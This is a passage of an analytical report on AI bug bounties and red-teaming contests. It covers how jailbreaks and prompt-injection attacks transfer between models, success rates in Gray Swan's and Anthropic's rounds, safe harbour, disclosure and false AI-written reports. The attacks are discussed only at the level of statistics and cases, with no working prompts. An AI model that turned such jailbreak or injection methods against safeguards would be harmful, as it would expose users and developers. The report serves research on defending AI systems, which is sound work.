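The team also tested whether attacks that had worked on one model would work on the others. Attacks that succeeded against the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. With small changes, one attack worked for 58% of the target behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A report to one firm's bounty programme may therefore describe a problem that several other firms have, but those firms may not hear about it.

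Finally, the team selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. A single attack produced a violation for 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attacks were enough for nearly all behaviours on most models. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the contest. These rates apply to an attacker who already has a library of proven methods, so they don't measure how often a newcomer would succeed. Developers have since replaced the models.

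Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform on 20 October 2026 with a competition on indirect injection. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes, funded by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. The rules require a human participant to direct each AI agent under test, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves.

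Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that entrants in the company's first contest, in September 2024, broke some open models within minutes. He said that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but usually no more than about a day. Developers have since made their models much more robust, he said, and fewer people are now able and willing to attack them, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill. If the success rate is lower in the 2026 contest than in 2025, both changes could be responsible.

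### What does a round without a winner prove?

Finding a universal jailbreak proves that a system can be broken, but a round that ends without one shows only that those participants did not find one in the time they had and for the money offered.

Anthropic's public demonstration shows how a contest's result can depend on when it ends. If the company had closed it after five days, it would have reported that nobody had passed. One universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours is also a low enough rate to miss by chance. At that rate, attackers in the earlier closed round, with its 4,720 hours, would still have found none about 28% of the time. The published effort against the production version was smaller, at 1,736 hours, and a round of that length would have found none about 63% of the time.

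At 95% confidence, 1,736 hours without a success rules out only rates above about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours. Ten people working full time would reach 580 hours in a week and a half. The calculation also treats all hours as equal, which they clearly are not. An expert's fiftieth hour is probably worth more than the first hour of fifty beginners.

Direct evidence shows that the choice of attackers matters. No participant in Anthropic's bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system in 569,000 queries, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. This finding belonged in the main comparison because it shows that a round without a winner can miss universal jailbreaks.

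Time and prizes limit what participants will attempt. In Anthropic's first closed round, the average active participant worked about 26 hours. The one universal jailbreak that bounty hunters found for the later exchange classifier took 100 hours, according to its finder. If a skilled attacker expects 100 hours of work to bring a one-in-five chance of a $35,000 reward, the expected pay is $70 an hour, but the attacker will probably earn nothing. Many people who could win would reasonably do something else. Paying only the first winner, as OpenAI did in its early rounds, further lowers each participant's chance of being paid.

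Such rounds are still useful. Sharma and colleagues worry mainly about non-experts who want a model to guide them through a dangerous process. If experienced attackers with a fast automated grader need dozens of hours to get most of the answers, an amateur without one will probably need longer. That argument is much weaker for a well-funded group, and weaker still once someone publishes a working method that amateurs can copy.

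A result also applies only to the version that participants attacked. The software around a classifier can undo its protection, as the error in Anthropic's first round showed. Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular human testing alongside automated tests.

Organisers could learn more from a round in which nobody breaks the new system if they also included a system they know how to break. Anthropic, for instance, could hide the names of its systems, as Gray Swan does, and give some participants the last-generation version, for which earlier bounty hunters found four universal jailbreaks. If participants broke the old version several times but never the new one, Anthropic would have good evidence of progress. If they broke neither, the more likely explanation would be that the round had too few skilled people or too little time.

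## Do returning researchers find more than newcomers?

In most published data on bug bounties, a small group of researchers finds a large share of the flaws. It is much less clear whether returning helps these researchers find more flaws or whether skilled researchers are more likely to return. Almost all the data concern ordinary software, and most date from before 2025.

### Two hypotheses

Suppose the maker of Anna's assistant has paid Ben for his first report. He now knows how the assistant displays images, which messages it can search and what triage staff want in a report. If this knowledge builds up, Ben's fifth report should describe a deeper flaw than his first, and the firm should try to keep him.

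But after a few months, Ben may also have tried everything that would occur to someone with his skills and habits. The firm would then get more from a newcomer who looks at the product differently, even one who is no more skilled.

A good test would track how much the same person finds per hour over time and compare that with what newcomers find per hour in the same product. Most studies count only reports or payments, which don't show how hard anyone worked or how often people looked and found nothing.

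### What happened when Google raised its rewards

The most detailed comparison of veterans and newcomers comes from Google's records. Wang and colleagues studied 957 vulnerabilities that 487 researchers reported from January 2023 to December 2024, about two per person. In July 2024, Google raised its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010. Its rewards had barely changed since 2013, and the team knew of no large increase at the main competing programmes during the study, so the raise was a good opportunity to see how researchers respond to money.

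| Kind of flaw | Per month before | Per month after | Change in number | Change in average reward paid | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 35.38 | 48.33 | +37% | +177% | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.88 | 15.33 | +55% | +230% | 0.24 |
| High merit | 1.50 | 4.67 | +211% | +157% | 1.34 |

"High merit" means Google's reviewers marked the report as exceptional. Elasticity is the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average reward. At an elasticity of 0.21, doubling the average reward brings in about 21% more flaws, and at 1.34 it more than doubles the number of flaws.

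Google received reports of about 13 more flaws a month after the increase. (The monthly averages imply a total of about 927 flaws, not 957, so they may leave out some months.) The increase was expensive if the aim was only to get more reports. Google's monthly spending on these rewards rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, or nearly $11,500 for each additional flaw, because it also paid more for flaws that researchers would have reported anyway.

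But Google mainly wanted better reports, and it seems to have got them. Researchers reported about 28 high-merit flaws in six months, roughly as many as in the previous eighteen months. They also found three more flaws a month in the top tier, which covers products where a flaw could have global impact. The elasticity for that tier was 7.24, but because there were so few flaws, the 95% confidence interval was about 2 to 32. Google also described its tiers differently in the new reward table, so relabelling may account for part of the rise.

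To test whether the higher rewards caused these changes, the team fitted one trend line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, then measured the gap between them in July. If nothing else changed that month, the gap is the immediate effect of the higher rewards. The gap was about ten more flaws a month overall, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −8 to 28, so there may have been no effect on the total. For top-tier flaws, the gap was about 2.3 a month, which was statistically significant. For high-merit flaws, it was about four a month, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. This method may understate the effect, because a serious flaw can take months to find.

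Two of Google's other programmes, for abuse and for open-source software, served as a comparison because their posted rewards had not changed. The number of flaws found through them each month rose by 11%, which was not statistically significant. But the average reward they paid rose by 76%, so they may have been a less stable benchmark than they appear.

Publicity around the launch of the separate cloud programme in October 2024 may also have attracted researchers. When the team excluded flaws in cloud products from the count, the total no longer rose, but the numbers of top-tier and high-merit flaws still did. In December 2024, Google also offered a large grant to a few top researchers, which drew them away from ordinary reporting. The team left out all findings from grants and special events. This makes the effect of the rewards easier to see, but it removes some of the work of the researchers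 most likely to be regulars.

### Who found the additional flaws?

Wang and colleagues defined a veteran as anyone who had previously sent the programme a report. Veterans' share of all flaws did not clearly change after the increase, but both veterans and newcomers contributed more top-tier and high-merit flaws. The paper presents these results as shares of the total, but two shares of the same total can't both rise, so the number of these flaws from each group must have risen.

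The veterans' results are some evidence that people don't quickly run out of flaws to find. If the veterans had already found everything they could, a higher reward would not have helped. Wang and colleagues suggest that the old rewards were too low to justify the effort of looking for the most serious flaws. The veterans may also have turned to Google products they had previously ignored, in which case their new finds are little evidence of how long one person can keep finding flaws in one product.

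The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, and most of them never found a valid flaw. But a small group who joined after the increase found many more flaws in their first six months than earlier newcomers had, and the difference wasn't due to a single outlier. None of this group had come from the other Google programmes in the study, though a few of the newcomers who found top-tier or high-merit flaws had.

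Wang and colleagues think some of these productive newcomers may have come from other companies' programmes, but they had no data to check this. Their definition counts someone who has spent ten years finding flaws in Facebook as a newcomer, and someone whose only report Google rejected in 2019 as a veteran. The study is therefore better evidence about familiarity with Google's programme than about experience in general.

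Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants are "incidental" researchers, who look for flaws as a hobby or report one they happen to notice, and that a minority are professionals who rely on the income. Higher rewards would mainly affect the professionals, which would explain why Google attracted better newcomers but not more of them.

In 2025, the number of flaws kept rising, but top-tier and high-merit flaws tapered off later in the year, possibly because researchers had already found many of the easier ones in late 2024. More newcomers also joined in 2025, perhaps because AI tools had made it easier to start. By then other companies had raised their rewards and Google had added products, so the team did not try to separate the causes.

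### Does each researcher run out of flaws to find?

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) provides the main evidence for the second hypothesis. It uses the dates and amounts of rewards from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, up to February 2016. Most programmes received a burst of reports in the first weeks, then the pace fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. By that formula, a programme gets about 40% as many reports in its tenth month as in its first.

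Maillart and colleagues numbered each person's rewards within a programme in the order they were earned. The frequency of a kth reward fell as k^−1.85, so tenth rewards were only about 1.4% as common as first rewards. The total amount a researcher had earned by the kth reward grew as k^1.40. The team multiplied the two to measure the expected payoff from staying with one programme. This payoff fell as k^−0.45, so at the tenth reward it was only about 35% of its value at the first. When they counted each person's rewards across all programmes, the same measure grew as k^0.19 and was about 1.5 times as high at the tenth reward as at the first. On these figures, researchers can expect to gain more by moving to other programmes than by staying with one.

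Researchers seemed to move to new programmes when they opened. In the simplest version of the analysis, each existing programme received about 1.2 fewer reports a month for every new programme that opened on HackerOne. Older programmes lost fewer reports than younger ones, although the team had expected them to lose the most. Perhaps the people still working on an old programme were specialists who had little interest in a new one.

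Programmes with twice as many researchers also had about 2.1 times as many flaws. Maillart and colleagues concluded that firms should focus on recruiting new people, even at the expense of keeping those who have already done well. But large and popular products probably have more flaws and more people looking for them, so adding researchers to a given programme might help less than this comparison suggests.

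HackerOne draws nearly the opposite lesson from its own data. Repeat contributors made up only six of the 16 people who took part in an average programme each month, but they filed most of the resolved reports on its platform and earned an even larger share of the money. The average reward also rose with each further valid report a person made to the same programme. HackerOne concludes that researchers find more valuable flaws as they get to know the code, and advises firms to reward loyalty. It has a commercial interest in keeping its customers' best researchers active.

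HackerOne cites Maillart and colleagues for the rising rewards, so the disagreement is about what the rise means. A made-up example shows why the rise alone can't resolve that disagreement. Suppose 100 people join a programme. Ninety each find one flaw worth $200 and leave. The other ten are much more skilled, and each finds twenty flaws worth $1,000 apiece at a steady pace.

Second rewards are then only a tenth as common as first rewards because the ninety chose to leave. The average reward rises from $280 for a first report to $1,000 for a second because only the ten remain, and they were just as good on their first day as on their last. These figures could be misread as showing that most people ran out of flaws to find and that the rest learned the product. A wider mix of skills would produce smoother curves, much like the published ones.

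Maillart and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on working hours. They also treat a person who stops looking as if their chance of another find had dropped to zero. That is reasonable in a model of payoffs, but it means we can't tell from the model whether people stopped because they were bored or because there were no flaws left to find.

A fall in reports across a whole programme is just as ambiguous. An earlier study by Zhao, Grossklags and Liu found that reports fell in most of the busier HackerOne programmes. According to Penn State's *IST researchers aim to help companies fortify cyber defenses*, the team took the decline as a sign that security was improving. Researchers leaving for newer programmes would have produced the same decline. The burst of reports when a programme opens may also exaggerate how quickly a product runs out of flaws. When Grossklags presented the study,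 he suggested that some researchers had saved up flaws before the programme opened, according to the FTC's *PrivacyCon Segment 4 Transcript* (2016).

### How unequally are the findings spread?

Both hypotheses depend partly on how many people find more than one or two flaws. In *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs*, Hata, Guo and Babar (2017) counted 2,504 contributors in the public halls of fame of 82 programmes. About 60% had earned only one reward. The most active 20% had earned 64% of the rewards and everyone else 36%, so a firm that dealt only with its best researchers could miss many flaws.

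Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) reviews a second dataset, from a study by Ellis and colleagues of 61 HackerOne programmes over 23 months and Facebook's programme over 45 months. The 7% of participants who found ten or more flaws earned 1,622 rewards, or 39% of the total. The top seven participants in Facebook's programme found an average of 39 flaws each, or nearly one a month.

That is evidence that a few people can keep finding flaws in one company's products for a long time. It is also close to the limit of about 40 rewards per person and programme that Maillart and colleagues give in their text, though their caption gives 400. But Facebook kept changing during those years, so some of the flaws its top researchers found may have been newly introduced.

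Ellis and colleagues recommended paying more for each successive valid report to keep the best people from leaving, and OpenAI's loyalty tiers are similar. Trail of Bits, itself a consultancy, reasonably asks why a firm wouldn't hire such people as consultants instead. The top 1% of participants had reported to nearly five programmes on average, so many of them were not loyal to a single firm.

The Chinese platform Wooyun drew reports from a much broader group of people. Zhao, Grossklags and Chen (2014), in *An exploratory study of white hat behaviors in a web vulnerability disclosure*, counted 16,446 reports from 3,254 people over three and a half years, about five each. They concluded that the community as a whole mattered more than a few experts, and advised firms to attract as many people as possible, according to Route Fifty's *More white hats improve security, researchers demonstrate*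 (2015). But Wooyun accepted reports about almost any organisation's website, so someone who had run out of ideas on one site could try the same technique on thousands of others. The results are therefore weak evidence of how long people can keep finding flaws in a single product.

*A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (Ruohonen and Allodi, 2018) reports a large gap in productivity on Open Bug Bounty, another platform for reports about websites. Ruohonen and Allodi thought the gap probably reflected differences in knowledge and the use of automated tools. Someone using an automated scanner can be very productive without learning much about any one product.

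Hata and colleagues also found two kinds of active contributor. Most worked across many programmes, while a smaller group concentrated on the browsers Chromium and Firefox. Seven people answered the team's survey. The generalists said they needed at most six hours to find and report a flaw, while most of the specialists said between one day and a week. Two of the specialists later explained that they worked only several hours a week themselves while their computers ran all the time. This fits the first hypothesis, since someone who has set up a machine to test one browser has good reason to keep using it, but seven people are far too few to establish a pattern.

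In *Productivity and patterns of activity in bug bounty programs*, Luna, Allodi and Cremonini (2019) compared HackerOne's open community with a closed Google programme for selected employees. They warn against general comparisons between programmes because they found that differences in people and software could lead to wrong conclusions. The same problem affects combining Google's results with those from HackerOne and Wooyun.

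### What changes when the product is an AI system?

The published figures for AI bounties do little to show whether returning researchers find more than newcomers. The OpenAI and Google totals discussed earlier do not separate the two groups. Anthropic invited both to its May 2025 jailbreak round, but its published counts combine them. Wang and colleagues report that the number of high-merit flaws in Google's abuse programme rose in 2025 and that most of the additional ones concerned AI products, but they do not say how many came from returning researchers. Most documented cases of researchers getting around a fix come from two people.

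The older results may not carry over, because a model can change much faster than a researcher runs out of ideas. Suppose an assistant starts with ten flaws that Ben is able to find, and each month he finds a fifth of those that remain. He finds two in the first month, but by the seventh he is finding only about one every two months. If updates add one such flaw a month, his yield instead settles at one a month, even though he has not become any better at finding flaws. A steady yield from a returning researcher is therefore weak evidence of learning when the product keeps changing.

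Maillart and colleagues recommend that firms tell researchers about major updates, and perhaps raise rewards for a while, to give an old programme another burst of attention. This seems especially useful for AI products. Returning researchers have old attacks ready to retry, but this advantage should matter less as firms automate their retests. Returning researchers would then be most useful for spotting which new features deserve attention.

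Some of a veteran's knowledge may also transfer more easily between AI systems than between ordinary software products. Maillart and colleagues distinguish knowledge of a particular product from knowledge of a particular kind of flaw. Someone who has learned to write prompt injections for one assistant can try them on a competitor's, and Gray Swan's contest showed that attacks on one model often work on others. A newcomer to the programme who has attacked several other agents may therefore do better at prompt injection than a veteran who knows only one. Knowledge of a single product should matter more for attacks like Parameter's, which depended on how several parts of ChatGPT's website worked together.

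AI tools could further narrow the gap between veterans and newcomers by helping people learn an unfamiliar product faster. They could also widen it if experienced researchers are better at choosing targets for an AI agent and recognising false results. Google's data for 2025 show that more newcomers found valid flaws, but not whether they found as many as veterans did.

### What data would decide the question?

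A firm could publish most of what is missing without naming anyone. For each report, it would need to give:

- a random code for the researcher, the date, and the number of earlier reports, both valid and rejected
- the product, the model version and whether the flaw depended on the model
- the severity, the attack path and whether the report was a duplicate
- an estimate of the hours worked, including sessions that found nothing

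Outsiders could use the codes to follow the same person over time, which would avoid the mistake in the example of the 100 participants. They could also compare people who started in the same month, including those who soon left. The model version would show whether a late find was a flaw the researcher had missed for months or one introduced by a recent update.

Working hours are the hardest thing to measure, because firms usually see only the reports. AI developers have an advantage over most firms because attacks on a hosted model leave usage logs. Anthropic used such logs to estimate total working time in its first jailbreak bounty. It could do the same for each participant and publish the average yield for first-time and returning entrants.

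Even with these records, the fact that people choose whether to return would remain a problem, but an experiment could address it. Before releasing a new version of an agent, a firm could recruit researchers with similar experience elsewhere and randomly assign half of them to work on the old version for three months. Both groups would then get the new version on the same day, with the same pay and hours. If the group that knew the old version found more serious flaws, familiarity with the product would be the most likely reason.

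If 10% of newcomers and 20% of people familiar with the product found a serious flaw, the experiment would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That total of about 400 is more than twice the number of people who took an active part in Anthropic's first jailbreak round. Developers could pool their results, or plant flaws of varying difficulty so that more participants found something.

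The firm should also count the flaws that only one group found. Suppose the familiar group finds 30 flaws and the newcomers find 20. If the groups have only five flaws in common, the newcomers have added 15 that the familiar group missed, but if all 20 are among the 30, they have added none.

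## What keeps researchers in a programme, and what drives them away?

Bounty hunters rate money and the chance to learn as the main benefits of their work, and slow or unsatisfactory replies as the main problems. People who test AI models also risk losing the accounts they need for testing. More recently, their reports have had to compete for attention with worthless ones written by AI tools.

### What bounty hunters say they want

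The most systematic evidence on motives comes from Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, 2023). They asked 56 bounty hunters to list everything that mattered to them and condensed the answers into 54 factors. They then had another 159 hunters rate each factor and interviewed 24 people about their reasons.

From the ratings, the team calculated a worth score, π, for each factor. Leaving ties aside, the chance that a hunter rates factor A above factor B is π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)). Money scored 0.191 as a benefit and learning 0.170, so a hunter would put money ahead of learning only about 53% of the time. Reputation scored just 0.048, and a hunter would put money ahead of it about 80% of the time. These were the top five factors in three of the groups:

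| Rank | Benefits of bug bounties | Problems | Reasons to choose a programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Money (0.191) | Slow or missing replies (0.130) | Scope (0.156) |
| 2 | Learning (0.170) | Unsatisfactory responses, such as a lowered severity (0.120) | Expected reward (0.120) |
| 3 | Enjoyment (0.140) | Unclear scope (0.082) | Reward rules (0.117) |
| 4 | Safe harbour (0.118) | Poor support from the platform (0.079) | Familiar technology (0.113) |
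| 5 | Flexible work (0.095) | Duplicates (0.078) | Safe harbour (0.098) |

Scores can be compared only within a column. The high score for learning makes sense because few hunters make a living from bounties. Of the 115 people in the rating survey who reported their bounty income, 90 earned less than $30,000 a year.

When interviewees described slow replies, some meant the wait for a first answer and others meant the wait for a severity grade, a payment or a repair. Four said they could accept a late payment if the firm kept them informed. Retraining a model may take months, but AI developers could easily keep researchers informed in the meantime, because an update takes minutes to write. Rehberger and Tenable both published ways around ChatGPT's image check after OpenAI did not answer repeated requests for an update.

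Sixteen of the 24 interviewees had disagreed with a firm's assessment of a report. Eight thought staff had misunderstood reports, and five suspected firms of avoiding payment. Hosting platforms can mediate but generally can't overrule the firm, and four interviewees thought the platforms favoured the firms that pay them.

Two interviewees said they sometimes don't report a possible flaw because they expect an argument about scope. Firms never find out about these unfiled reports. The problem may be worse for AI products, whose scope is often hard to interpret. Anthropic's own triage staff wrongly closed Rehberger's report on Claude as out of scope.

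One hunter preferred a programme with modest rewards because they knew the product well enough to submit more reports. This suggests that familiarity helps returning researchers, though it is only one person's account.

Akgul and colleagues collected their data in 2019 and 2020, before bounties covered today's chatbots. They recruited mainly active hunters, many of whom had recently published a report, so people who had given up are largely missing from the sample. The study is therefore better evidence of why hunters switch programmes than of why they stop hunting.

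### Testing a model can break its terms of use

Developers' terms of use commonly forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, but researchers who study jailbreaks have to try. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed seven developers' policies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* and found that the terms let firms close a researcher's account or even take legal action. Some of those terms have since changed.

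"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney, which makes an image generator. The paper withholds most details to protect the researchers, so outsiders cannot check these cases. In the one case it describes, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its model plagiarised images. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and Midjourney blocked credit cards and e-mail addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account.

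Suspending an account is especially harmful to a returning researcher, who needs it to test whether a fix works. It can also interrupt unrelated work that depends on the same model.

Two US laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what the owner authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. A developer could try to use either law against someone who makes a model behave in an unintended way, though it is unclear how well either would apply.

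The account suspensions are better documented than legal action over AI research. Longpre and colleagues' examples of legal action against researchers come from conventional software. Their closest AI example is from a lawsuit the New York Times brought against OpenAI. When OpenAI tried to have the suit dismissed, it alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself in a copyright case, so its argument is weak evidence that developers will sue safety researchers.

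Fear can still affect what people study. According to the 2024 paper, researchers may choose milder attacks, or test text when images or tools would be more revealing. This claim is based on informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, all of whom had gone ahead with such research, so people who were too worried to start are missing here as well.

The hunters Akgul and colleagues surveyed rated legal threats as the second least important problem, but safe harbour was among their top five reasons for choosing a programme. These results are compatible because six interviewees would not consider a programme without safe harbour, so they probably met few threats in the programmes they chose.

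### How far does safe harbour reach?

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two promises. A legal safe harbour would rule out lawsuits over good-faith research and waive the terms of use that forbid it. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts, let them appeal suspensions, and restore their access if the developer had made a mistake.

The technical promise not to suspend researchers is harder to keep because researchers and attackers may send the same prompts. The 2024 proposal suggests that universities or non-profits vet researchers in advance and give them traceable access keys, or that an independent reviewer check suspensions afterwards.

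Vetting by universities would probably miss many bounty hunters. In the rating survey by Akgul and colleagues, 53 of the 153 people who reported their education had none beyond secondary school. An appeals process would suit them better, if it worked quickly enough for them to finish their tests.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter supporting the proposal. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover some research on model problems after seeing an early draft. Cohere allowed adversarial testing but made no explicit legal promise. Klyman and colleagues want lawmakers to require safe harbour if firms don't offer it voluntarily.

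On 20 January 2026, the bounty platform HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. A firm that adopts it agrees not to take legal action, grants limited exemptions from restrictive terms of use, and supports the researcher if someone else sues over authorised work. The safe harbour covers attempts to bypass safeguards and produce unintended outputs, as well as conventional security testing of AI systems.

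HackerOne also advises that a firm should not be the only judge of whether research was in good faith, and should not withdraw protection retroactively. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved that judgement for themselves, so a researcher who annoyed either firm could not be sure of the protection it had promised.

HackerOne's AI safe harbour is optional, whereas its older safe harbour for conventional security research is on by default in new programmes. HackerOne named customers, including Anthropic, in the launch announcement but did not say that any of them had adopted the new terms. Its record of Anthropic's closed disclosure programme lists the older safe harbour but not the AI version. Anthropic's current bounty may or may not have adopted the AI version.

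Adopting safe harbour doesn't change a programme's scope. A firm could promise not to sue someone for a jailbreak and still refuse to pay for it. That may suit an academic who wants to publish, but it gives a bounty hunter little reason to do the work.

HackerOne's terms also apply only to AI systems that the adopting firm owns or controls. This limit matters more for agents, which are useful largely because they connect to other firms' systems. OpenAI's safety bounty requires anyone testing risks from MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, to obey the terms of any third parties involved. If Ben's attack on Anna's assistant passes through another company's calendar, the assistant's maker can't promise that the calendar company won't sue him.

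A firm's promise also can't prevent a criminal prosecution. In 2022, the US Department of Justice said prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said this policy may not cover all AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The department's definition refers to testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability", and it is doubtful whether a chatbot's instructions for making a poison count as either.

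Some material is illegal whatever the purpose. In many places, a researcher who gets an image model to produce sexual images of children may commit a crime just by keeping the evidence. Only lawmakers or prosecutors can deal with that problem.

### Who gets to learn about a flaw?

Anyone who reads about an attack that still works can use it, which is a good reason to keep the details confidential until a fix is ready. Anthropic's disclosure terms, as quoted by CyberScoop, require researchers to notify the company before telling the public or a third party. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

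The non-disclosure agreement for OpenAI's biology bounties is much more restrictive. Keeping a biological jailbreak secret is arguably justified even after OpenAI has fixed its own model, because the same method may work on a competitor's, as often happened in Gray Swan's contest.

AI developers have good reason to share reports with competitors whose models could have the same flaw. In the FLARE-AI paper, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that this happens, and they think competition discourages it. If a researcher reports an attack to one developer and signs an agreement not to discuss it, users of other assistants with the same flaw may stay exposed.

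Firms could keep the working attack secret but publish the results, as Anthropic has done for its own rounds. OpenAI could do the same for its biology bounties and let participants notify other affected developers.

A programme that forbids researchers to publish their reports may lose few of them over it, so departures are unlikely to force a change. Akgul and colleagues interviewed 24 hunters, and 18 mentioned learning from published reports, which made it the most common way to learn. But in the rating survey, a programme's willingness to allow publication scored only 0.027 as a reason to choose it. Hunters want to read other people's reports but care much less whether their own programme publishes any. When programmes keep reports secret, newcomers have less to learn from.

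GitHub passes non-identifying details from a report to an affected third party only after notifying the researcher and getting a promise that the third party will not sue. It shares the researcher's name only with written permission. AI developers could adopt the same rules, since each additional firm that sees a report might object to the testing.

Reports of jailbreaks that are already public should be the easiest for developers to share with each other, since attackers can find the methods online. One stated aim of Anthropic's jailbreak bounty is to encourage people to report such jailbreaks through one central channel.

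### One report for several developers

FLARE-AI, a shared reporting form that Longpre and colleagues proposed in June 2026, would let a researcher notify several developers at once. Researchers now have to find out which reporting systems apply and fill in a different form for each. Only three of the 12 systems that the team surveyed allow anonymous reports.

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: has the flaw already caused harm, could someone exploit it maliciously, and does it involve sexual material about children? If the last answer is yes, the form directs Ben to the appropriate authorities and ends. Otherwise, it shows only the questions that fit his case. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30.

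FLARE-AI then produces a report in a standard format that other software can read. Based on the model Ben named, it suggests recipients such as the developer, CERT/CC and public databases of AI incidents. Ben chooses who receives the report, and he can also download it and send it himself. By default, the system does not store a copy.

The evidence that FLARE-AI works is still limited. In the summer of 2025, security researchers used early versions to write reports on real flaws they had already found. They pointed out ambiguous terms and places where the form needed an "unknown" option, and the team made changes. These sessions tested whether people could complete the form, but not whether it leads to more reports, faster triage or earlier repairs. The team leaves those questions to future work.

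Several recipients have promised to connect their systems, but existing bounty rules could interfere. A researcher who sends a report to three developers at once may break one firm's rule against telling third parties, and would presumably have to meet each firm's conditions separately to get paid. Developers could solve the disclosure problem by explicitly allowing confidential reports to other affected firms.

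FLARE-AI could also increase the staff time lost to false reports. Today, someone who invents a flaw in four products has to fill in four forms, but with automatic routing one submission could occupy staff at all four companies. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the system if it lacks proper access controls. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could check a report before it goes to everyone, though this would delay urgent warnings.

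### False reports and valid reports that arrive faster

The clearest case of AI-written reports ending a bounty is curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) says that curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, publicly complained about such reports in May 2025. The reports looked credible but contained invented evidence or shallow reasoning, and volunteers spent hours disproving them. curl closed its bounty eight months after his complaint.

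Two larger programmes have also restricted what they accept. GitHub split its bounty into public and private programmes in July 2026, and Google temporarily stopped accepting some reports through its open-source bounty. Of the three, only GitHub's clearly covers AI products, since GitHub paid a researcher for hijacking a coding agent. curl contains no AI model, and Google handles flaws in its AI products through a separate programme. There is good evidence that AI tools have strained bounties for ordinary software, but much less evidence about bounties for AI products.

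The number of incoming reports is a poor measure of the damage false reports do. A team that can check 100 reports a week might receive exactly 100, of which 20 are valid. If AI tools then add 80 false reports a week and staff pick reports at random, they will reach only about 11 valid ones a week, and the backlog will grow.

If the additional 80 reports are all valid, the total is still 180, but staff reach about 56 valid reports a week. The firm is short of triage staff and will soon be short of engineers, but it is also learning about far more real flaws. Closing the bounty would solve the first firm's problem, but the second firm would lose most of the benefit.

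AI tools can find real flaws, as Hacktron and Cathedral showed. Anthropic uses Claude to search widely used open-source software, and outside security firms check the findings before anyone notifies the maintainers. This makes the sender responsible for weeding out false reports. Few individual bounty hunters could afford to hire such a firm, but they can at least run the attack themselves before reporting it.

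Even a perfectly checked report creates work for whoever has to fix the flaw. Volunteers who used to receive two valid reports a month may not be able to handle twenty, and they need help with fixes more than a better way to filter reports.

### Why reviewers reject reports

Zheng and colleagues studied 9,942 published reports on HackerOne and found that reviewers had rejected 1,400 (14%). The true share is probably much higher, because researchers and firms have little reason to publish a rejected report. The study covers ordinary software, cloud services and connected devices, and does not identify which reports came from AI tools.

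The team categorised the reasons for rejecting reports of one kind of flaw, information disclosure. Some reports described issues that were out of scope or in another company's software. In others, the supposedly secret information was public, the credentials were only for testing, or the product was working as intended. Reviewers also rejected real flaws when the risk was too low. Many of these reports were honest mistakes that a careful person could make without using AI.

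The team also tested whether AI models could review reports. GPT-5 agreed with human reviewers on 82% of reports, but accepting every report would have produced about 86% agreement. Triage staff need help with plausible but false reports, and GPT-5 caught only 28% of invalid reports.

GPT-5 did much better on information disclosure when the team gave it similar past reports and the reasons for any rejections. It then caught 86% of the invalid reports, but human reviewers had accepted about 41% of the reports it rejected. A firm could use such a system to decide which reports staff read first, but should not let it close reports on its own.

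Reputation seemed to influence the human reviewers. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes. In 60% of the pairs, the researcher with the higher reputation got the better outcome, while in 25% the researcher with the lower reputation did. In the rest, the two researchers had equal reputations.

This evidence of favouritism is weaker than it looks. On HackerOne, an accepted report adds seven points to a researcher's reputation, and a spam report subtracts ten. If the team took the scores from current profiles, as it seems to have done, those scores already reflected the outcomes being studied. Similar reports may also deserve different decisions. In the paper's main example, the two reports concerned different companies' websites, and one reviewer said an attacker could not change anything sensitive.

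A second test used a model trained on past decisions. Of the reports it rejected, human reviewers had accepted 59% of those from researchers with high reputations and 31% of those from other researchers. Reviewers may have given established researchers the benefit of the doubt. Those researchers may also have put convincing evidence in videos and screenshots that the model could not see.

### What the filters cost newcomers

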